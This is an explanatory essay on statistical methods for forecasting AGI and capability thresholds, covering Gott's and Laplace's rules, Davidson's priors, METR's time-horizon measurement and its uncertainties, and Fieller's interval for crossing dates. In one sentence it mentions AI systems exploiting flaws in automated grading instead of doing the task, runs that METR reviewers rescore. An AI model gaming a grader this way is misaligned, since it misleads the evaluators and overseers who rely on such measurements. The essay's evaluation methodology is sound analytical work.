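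There are two further problems with using the rule for AI. The first is that the rule works only if the present is a random moment in the wait. Gott himself would not apply it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Many people ask when AGI will arrive because AI systems have recently become impressive. If that happens late in the wait, the present is not a random moment either. The second problem is that the rule estimates when the wait will end, but not whether it will end with AGI or with researchers giving up.

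### The prior behind the rule

Caves (2008), a physicist, argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the random-moment argument predicts nothing once the age is known. He agrees with Gott that, in a large collection of processes that began at random times and are still going, half are in the first half of their lives. But this is true of the collection as a whole, before anyone has looked at the ages. A forecaster who learns that a process is 50 years old should compare it only with others that have reached 50, and how many of those will reach 100 depends on what they are. For a 50-year-old woman, Gott's rule gives a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

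Let S(*t*) be the prior probability that a process lasts at least a time *t*. Learning that it has reached age *a* rules out every shorter duration and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones alone. The chance that it lasts at least *Y* times its age from now is therefore

S((1 + *Y*)*a*) / S(*a*).

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) at every age only if S(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*. Half of the processes that reach a given age must then reach twice that age, whether the age is a minute or a century. Statisticians call such a prior scale-free because it has no typical lifespan. Its density over the total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*².

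Gott also gives a Bayesian derivation, but he starts from a density of 1/*T* and gets the other factor of 1/*T* by assuming that the process is observed at a random moment. Caves replies that this second factor cancels, because longer processes are more likely to be under way when someone looks. They disagree about which prior leads to the rule but reach the same posterior.

Neither prior adds up to one, so neither is an ordinary probability distribution. Gott suggested cutting his off below some tiny duration and above some huge one, such as 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* objects that this leaves almost no probability for any ordinary range. A 1/*T* prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten, and the range up to that cutoff contains at least five million of them, so a duration between one year and a thousand years would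 have a prior probability of less than one in a million.

In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. To settle the matter, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Under the rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, but Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest, which "are special by definition". By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

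The oldest dogs are a relevant subset for the rule's even-chance prediction because their age shows that they are near the end of their lives. Whether 70 years is early or late in the wait for AGI depends on how long such waits last, and the rule doesn't include that information.

The case for the rule is strongest when the person using it knows only how long the event has lasted. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers on another planet. She knows nothing about geysers, but a clock beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. If one clock reads 10 minutes and another 10 years, it seems reasonable to expect the second geyser to go on for longer. If her predictions shouldn't depend on when she arrives, or on whether the clock counts minutes or years, then Gott's prior is the only one she can use.

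Monton and Kierland accept that this rarely describes real cases. Someone who comes across a minute-old marriage shouldn't give it an even chance of ending in the next minute, because she knows roughly how long marriages last. They still think that something that has lasted longer can often be expected to continue for longer, but not by the exact amounts Gott calculates. Forecasters know far more about AI than the visitor knows about geysers, so they also have little reason to use Gott's exact amounts.

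### Counting years as failed trials

*Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) shows that one of Gott's conclusions is mathematically equivalent to Pierre-Simon Laplace's much older rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and its prior makes every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely.

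For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every one so far has failed. With Laplace's prior, the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability that 70 failures are followed by ten more is therefore (1/81) ÷ (1/71), or 71/81. That leaves

1 − 71/81 ≈ 12%

for success within the next ten years, almost the same as Gott's 12.5%. Starting in 2012 gives 1 − 15/25, or 40%.

The small gap between the two rules comes from the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If a trial is a year, that chance is 11/21, or about 52%. The answers differ because the first calculation starts with a 50% chance of an earthquake per decade and the second with a 50% chance per year.

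Their solution is to make the trials ever shorter. After a time *T* without a success, the chance of going a further time *t* without one becomes 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), which is Gott's rule again. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this version still makes early success too likely when the record is short and there are good reasons to think that success will take a long time. The 14-year calculation for deep learning is open to this objection.

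### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to repair Laplace's rule for AGI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much labour and computing power had gone into AI research, and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what probability she should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

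After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, that at least one of the next 16 trials will succeed. Davidson thought this was far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability". If this is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his framework the chance of success on the next trial, after *n* failures, is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300, which gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years. The 64 failures then lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because early failures are likely when the starting chance is so low. This gives about a 4% chance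 of AGI by 2036.

This also makes the starting point less important. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of the event happening by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 only raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. But the answer now depends on the 1/300, and there is little evidence for that number. Davidson looked at comparable efforts, including 11 major scientific and technological advances that had taken a median of 75 years, and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all of his arguments for it "fairly weak".

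He also defined trials by growth in the total work done by researchers, which gave a central estimate of 8%, and by growth in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, which gave 15%. Both were higher than 4% because he expected these inputs to grow quickly, so more trials would occur before 2036. For his overall estimate, he initially gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. After he adjusted the weights for the failures so far, the estimate was about 8%.

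Other inputs Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He called this a large confidence interval but did not state a confidence level for it. The range shows how much the estimate changes when one person varies his own assumptions, and Davidson expected other people's estimates to differ.

### A constant chance, and the evidence left out

All of these calculations assume that the chance of success per trial never changes. The estimate falls with each failure only because the forecaster is learning about a fixed number. This assumption is hard to believe for a specific invention. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in a thousand attempts, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the time Thomas Edison was testing filaments, each test had a real chance of success. Researchers in 1957 had nothing like today's computers, so their failure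 to build AGI is weak evidence about the chance of success in 2027.

Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference. He tried alternatives in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades these agreed with his main framework to within a factor of two, because the forecaster is assumed not to know how many steps remain and only one might be left. This is a fair defence for someone who has been in isolation since 1956, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can look at the AI systems and see which steps researchers have already completed.

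Davidson left that evidence out on purpose and listed the omission among the framework's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Since then, the omission has come to make them too low. The framework counts the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Over the same period, AI systems learned to complete most of the tasks on demanding programming tests, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The versions that count researchers or computing power account for growth in both, but they also treat all past growth as failed trials.

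Trend-line forecasts use test results, which these rules ignore. Davidson meant his 2021 figure of 8% as a starting point for people to update on such evidence.

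## Measuring where an AI system stands

Forecasts based on test results need a scale that can measure both the AI systems of 2019 and those of 2026. Most benchmarks don't provide one. On a test hard enough for this year's systems, older ones score near zero, and within a year or two the newest systems score close to 100%. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit, introduced the time horizon to address this problem. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4, from 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of about 12 hours.

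The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the system works on its own. When AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From tasks to a curve

METR's second task set, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

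METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that using ordinary averages instead would raise the times by about 25%. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task is long would also raise them, while hiring top engineers would lower them. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

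The AI system then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs where the system exploited a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work, and they rescore those runs if necessary.

METR then fits a curve that relates success to human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, the formula gives a falling S-shape called a logistic curve. For Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so its predicted chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task.

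METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

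A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length is an average, and the chance can differ widely from one task to another. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for estimates of risk because someone who wants to misuse a system can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time, but GPT-5 failed about a third of these tasks on every attempt.

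### The bootstrap

A time horizon has no convenient pivot, because how the estimate varies depends on the unknown mix of easy and hard tasks that METR might have chosen. METR instead uses a bootstrap, redrawing the data many times with replacement and repeating the calculation each time.

The redrawing has three stages. The program first draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set of about 80, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. Next it recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, METR removes the lowest and highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval.

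Drawing families shows how much the horizon depends on which kinds of work METR put in the test. Drawing tasks shows how much it depends on the examples chosen within each kind, and drawing attempts accounts for luck from one run to the next. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) says that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty and often contributes a factor of two in each direction.

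In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best systems of the time. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can considerably lengthen a system's measured time horizon. Most of the 14 were machine-learning tasks or cybersecurity puzzles, which test skills that developers train for anyway.

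The bootstrap treats METR's tasks as a random sample from a larger population, which Kwa concedes is not well defined. Two systems that attempt the same tasks share some of the sampling error, so METR can compare them a little more precisely than it can measure either one. Kwa still warns against reading too much into small differences, such as whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

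### Running out of long tasks

To measure a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. As systems improved, the second kind became scarce.

| AI system | Set of tasks | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | second | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | second | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
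| o3 | second | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | second | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | first | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | second | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | second | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | second | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6.5 |

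All but the last two rows predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.

The first set had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. Opus 4.5 could do so many of the tasks that the upper limit for its time horizon was more than four times the point estimate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval is lopsided because some bootstrap redraws happen to leave out several of the long tasks that the system fails. Little then remains to pull the curve down, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

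In January 2026 METR released the second set, which dropped 15 tasks and added 73, bringing the number of long tasks to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the point estimate. Horizon estimates for other systems changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, and this is true of six of the seven systems for which it gives both. The exception is that version of GPT-4, whose old interval started at 4 minutes.

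Six out of seven is only limited reassurance, because the intervals are meant to allow for an entirely new set of tasks and 155 of the old ones were still there. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, in which case the quantity it was estimating also changed slightly. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, so adding long tasks also meant relying more on guesses about how long people would take.

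The extra tasks were adequate for only a few weeks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after the March correction. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval of 5 to 66 hours leaves it unclear whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the second set of tasks as nearly saturated.

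In May METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The upper limits for Mythos and Opus 4.6 are both beyond the longest task in the test, so they come from extending the curve into a region with no data. The interval for Mythos is half as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 in relative terms, but this doesn't show that METR measured Mythos twice as well.

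Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. The human times for the longest tasks are again estimates.

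### What the bootstrap leaves out

The bootstrap cannot reveal an error in the calculation itself, because every redraw of the data goes through the same calculation and the error affects the estimate and both ends of the interval together. METR found such an error in early 2026. Its code penalised steep curves, using a common technique called regularisation that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely, and this made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong system passes most of the tasks in the test, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a curve that falls too gently from there reaches 50% at too long a task length. Barry reports that removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

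Barry then looked for other choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Most of this analysis used Opus 4.6, the best system at the time, which therefore had the fewest difficult tasks to constrain its curve.

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed the data so that it passed all of them, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. This happened because the fitting method heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for a failure is the natural logarithm of one over the predicted chance of failing, so it is 2.3 if the curve predicted a 90% chance of success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Failures on short tasks therefore keep the fitted curve below certainty there, which makes it shallow everywhere. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter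 task length.

Barry tried about ten alternatives, including curves that always leave some chance of failure on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Barry then left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system performed best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

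**Public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a system on them. For most systems, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning problems. Success rates on four of them ranged from 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5 and from 86% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the answers. The scores are therefore probably genuine, but a few tasks added almost five hours to the horizon. The bootstrap partly allows for this, since some redraws leave most of those tasks out.

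The bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task listed at 16 hours might take 4. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the list. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest systems.

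The size of the effect is uncertain. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds increasing amounts of artificial error to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the standard calculation. But when Barry added about as much error as the data probably already contain, some simulations showed no change and others more than doubled the horizon. The true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

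An AI system's measured time horizon can depend on the software used to test it. When METR moved to a new testing program in January 2026, it ran five AI systems on the old tasks under both programs. Under the new program, o3's horizon was 78 minutes instead of 94, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 164 instead of 122. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty intervals around the estimates, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old program, probably because its prompts and tools suited them.

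Barry finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours would contain almost any answer. Nearly all of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizons of recent systems, so their effects do not cancel out. Correcting for errors in the human times and using only private tasks brings Opus 4.6 down to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. That is near the bottom of the published interval. If a developer had set a capability threshold at eight hours, the headline estimate would put Opus 4.6 over it, but several of Barry's alternatives would put it under.

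### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's standard curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same exam results. Their model lets difficulty rise with human time along a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. In the fuller of its two versions, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

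That version also drops the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If they were, a system's attempts at a given task should all have the same result about 60% of the time, but they do so 83% of the time. This fits with the GPT-5 results, in which the model either always passed or always failed two thirds of the tasks. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six tasks. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this because it redraws whole tasks and families, but an interval calculated by treating every attempt as separate evidence would be far too narrow.

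Their main finding is that, for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI system. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

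The flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to estimate. If a system succeeds at about half of the 3-minute tasks and about half of the 25-minute ones, a tiny change in its results can move the 50% point from 3 minutes to 25. For six systems whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals did not account for a flat stretch because METR's bootstrap assumed in every redraw that difficulty rises steadily.

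Their method predicted held-out results better than the single-slope curve on all 12 measures they used. The advantage is clearest when they pool all the systems, since for most individual systems it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It comes largely from systems of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding is more useful for interpreting the chart's history than for judging where the latest systems stand.

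Nguyen and Fithian also calculated ability scores for each system without using hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but in somewhat misleading units. That would matter for a threshold stated in hours, though not much for ranking systems. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours or has another flat or steep stretch there.

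### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Many users need a success rate higher than 50%, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa describes as "kind of an afterthought". They are calculated from the same two numbers, *h* and β, rather than measured separately. So a system's 80% horizon can even fall when the system gets better at very long tasks, because the extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

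Jonas Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss noted that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" could refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length or to a one-hour task picked at random.

Suppose a system has a 99%, 80% and 20% chance of completing three one-hour tasks. Its chance on the typical task is 80%, but its average chance is only 66%. The easy task can't offset the hard one because no chance can exceed 100%. To succeed 80% of the time on randomly chosen tasks, the system would need shorter ones. The two definitions, one based on the typical task and the other on the average, agree at 50% because in Moss's statistical model the easy tasks then raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it.

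Moss built a Bayesian model that estimates the horizon for both typical tasks and random ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on typical tasks and less than a minute on random ones, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figure to be an estimate for typical tasks, and argued that anyone deciding whether to hand over a task should use the figure for random ones.

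In the discussion that followed, Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, easy or hard, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Barry agreed. Moss withdrew the claim that METR was measuring typical tasks, but doubted that it was measuring random ones, because its method never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty.

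They all agreed that the random-task version is the one to aim for, but they got very different numbers. For the system that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's random-task figure was about 5 minutes. Barry had built another Bayesian version that also averaged over random tasks, and its 80% horizons for the best recent systems were about twice METR's.

Barry thought this was because Moss had treated the listed human times as exact. If an expert guesses that a one-hour task takes four hours, the task will look surprisingly easy for its length, and a task whose time is underestimated will look surprisingly hard. Moss's calculation treats the effects of these errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the random-task horizon. Barry had separated the guessed times from the measured ones. Moss, who had already warned that the human times needed proper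 treatment, replied that any such correction using the public data would depend heavily on the prior.

Barry's argument is stronger, given how large the errors in the human times appear to be. The later analysis for METR also supports it: correcting for those errors raised most 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, and some of the alternative curves doubled them. But the size of the correction is uncertain, and two careful statisticians estimating the same quantity got answers well over ten times apart, so the 80% horizon deserves much less trust than the 50% horizon.

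Current tasks can't measure horizons at higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR has at all lengths combined. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were impossible to pass, no system could score 99%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

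### Work that a program cannot grade

Even a precise horizon would apply only to the kind of work tested. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed criteria.

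Experience with a project also affects how long a task takes. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are slower than someone who already knows the code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, so a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day's work by an experienced employee.

For the November 2026 update, researchers tried to measure some of this harder-to-grade work directly. In one exercise, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, though the newest systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another exercise, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.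 OpenAI also found that its systems did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

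## Dating a threshold crossing from a trend line

Forecasters use time horizons mainly because they have grown so regularly. On a logarithmic scale, the leading AI systems fall close to a straight line, which can be extended to see when it reaches a threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates from METR's data that the 50% time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which would bring it to 40 hours, a human work-week, around December 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is another 2.06 doublings away, or 266 days at the same rate, so the line reaches it around September 2027.

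The time to the crossing is therefore a ratio:

time to crossing = remaining gap ÷ rate of progress.

The date of a crossing depends on the gap between current systems and the threshold and on the rate of progress, and both are estimates. The gap depends on how capable the best systems are now and on where the threshold lies on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal numbers of doublings are not equally hard, which makes a gap counted in doublings even less certain. The estimated rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. For the years since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its first set of tasks and 131 days with its second. For a threshold six doublings away, switching to the second set shortens the projected wait from 2.7 years to 2.2.

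*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, argues that a crossing date is meaningful only if, among other conditions, the threshold is measurable, the results are comparable over time, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the tests. Even then, calculating the date by dividing the remaining distance to the threshold by the rate of progress is unreliable if the true rate might be close to zero.

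### Fieller's interval

In a series of papers between the 1930s and the 1950s, the statistician Edgar Fieller derived an exact confidence interval for a ratio from a pivotal quantity.

Let *G* be the estimated gap in doublings and *b* the estimated slope of the trend in doublings a year. Their standard errors, the typical sizes of the errors in them, are *s*_G and *s*_b. Let *x* be the true number of years until the trend crosses the threshold. The true gap is exactly *x* times the true slope, so *G* − *xb* differs from zero only because of the errors in the two estimates. If these errors are independent and follow bell curves, *G* − *xb* also follows a bell curve, with variance *s*_G² + *x*²*s*_b². Dividing by the square root of the variance gives the pivot

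(*G* − *xb*) / √(*s*_G² + *x*²*s*_b²),

which follows the standard bell curve whatever the true gap and slope are. It lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability, so the forecaster keeps every value of *x* that puts it in that range. Squaring and collecting terms turns this condition into a quadratic inequality:

(*b*² − 1.96²*s*_b²)*x*² − 2*Gbx* + (*G*² − 1.96²*s*_G²) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola in *x*, and the 95% confidence set contains every *x* where the parabola is at or below zero. If the first coefficient is positive, the parabola opens upward, and the set is an ordinary interval between the two points where it crosses zero. If the coefficient is negative, the parabola opens downward, and the set contains either every *x* except those between two points, or every *x*.

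The first coefficient is positive only when the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. So if the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, the confidence set for the crossing date is infinite.

### Three forecasts with the same best guess

In each of these invented cases, the best guess is that the trend will cross the threshold in two years. The last column uses the delta method, the usual approximation.

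| Case | Gap in doublings (standard error) | Slope in doublings a year (standard error) | Fieller's 95% set, in years from now | Delta method's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (0.6) | 3 (0.5) | 1.4 to 3.1 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| B | 6 (0.6) | 3 (1.6) | later than 0.94, or more than 44 years ago | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| C | 1 (0.6) | 0.5 (1) | every date | −6.2 to 10.2 |

In case A, the slope is six standard errors from zero, and the inequality 8.04*x*² − 36*x* + 34.6 ≤ 0 holds when *x* is between 1.4 and 3.1 years. The interval extends further above two years than below because lowering the slope by a given amount delays the crossing by more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. METR's trend is like case A in that its slope is far from zero. The 95% interval for its doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between 2.3 and 3.4 doublings a year.

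In case B the slope is only 1.875 standard errors from zero, as might happen with a new test that few systems have taken. The first coefficient is now −0.83, and the set has two separate pieces. One covers dates more than 44 years ago, and the other covers every date later than 0.94 years from now. The earlier piece comes from the small chance that the trend is falling. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.14 to 6.14 doublings a year, and a line that is six doublings below the threshold today and falling by 0.14 a year was at the threshold about 44 years ago. If the forecaster is sure that the trend isn't falling, she can discard the earlier piece.

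In case C, neither the gap nor the slope is distinguishable from zero. The trend might have crossed the threshold already, might cross it soon or might be flat, and the data are compatible with any crossing date.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show all three outcomes in one picture. Put the slope on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the estimate that extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Every crossing time corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and longer times correspond to steeper lines. The confidence set consists of the times whose lines touch the ellipse. In case A the ellipse is well to the right of the vertical axis, so the lines form a narrow wedge. In case B it overlaps the axis, so the wedge includes the vertical line, where the slope is zero and the wait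 is infinite. In case C the ellipse contains the origin, so every line touches it.

The three cases assume that the errors in the gap and the slope are independent and that the scatter around the line is known. In a real fit, the two errors are usually correlated, because a line that is too steep also ends too high, which makes the remaining gap look too small. For many evenly spaced systems, the correlation is about −0.87, which alone would widen the range in case A to between 1.2 and 3.5 years. A forecaster with only a few systems must also estimate the scatter from those systems, which means using Student's t-distribution instead of the normal distribution. With five systems, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18, and the range in case A widens to between 1.1 and 4.4 years even if the errors are independent.

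### What the delta method hides

The delta method treats the ratio as if it changed in a straight line near the best guess. Its interval is

*G*/*b* ± 1.96 × (*G*/*b*) × √((*s*_G/*G*)² + (*s*_b/*b*)²).

In case A, the gap has an error of 10% and the slope has an error of 17%. Together they give an error of 19%, so the interval is two years plus or minus about nine months, which is close to Fieller's interval.

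In case B the slope's error is 53%, too large for the approximation to be accurate. If the slope is one standard error higher than estimated, the wait falls from 2 years to 1.3. If it is one standard error lower, the wait rises to 4.3 years, and at two standard errors lower the trend never reaches the threshold. The delta method treats the error in the wait as symmetrical and gives an upper limit of 4.1 years. That limit is too low, even though the result looks more sensible than Fieller's, because a true slope of one doubling a year is well within the range of error and would put the crossing six years away. The lower limit is also wrong, because it allows for a crossing that has already happened, although the gap is ten standard errors from zero.

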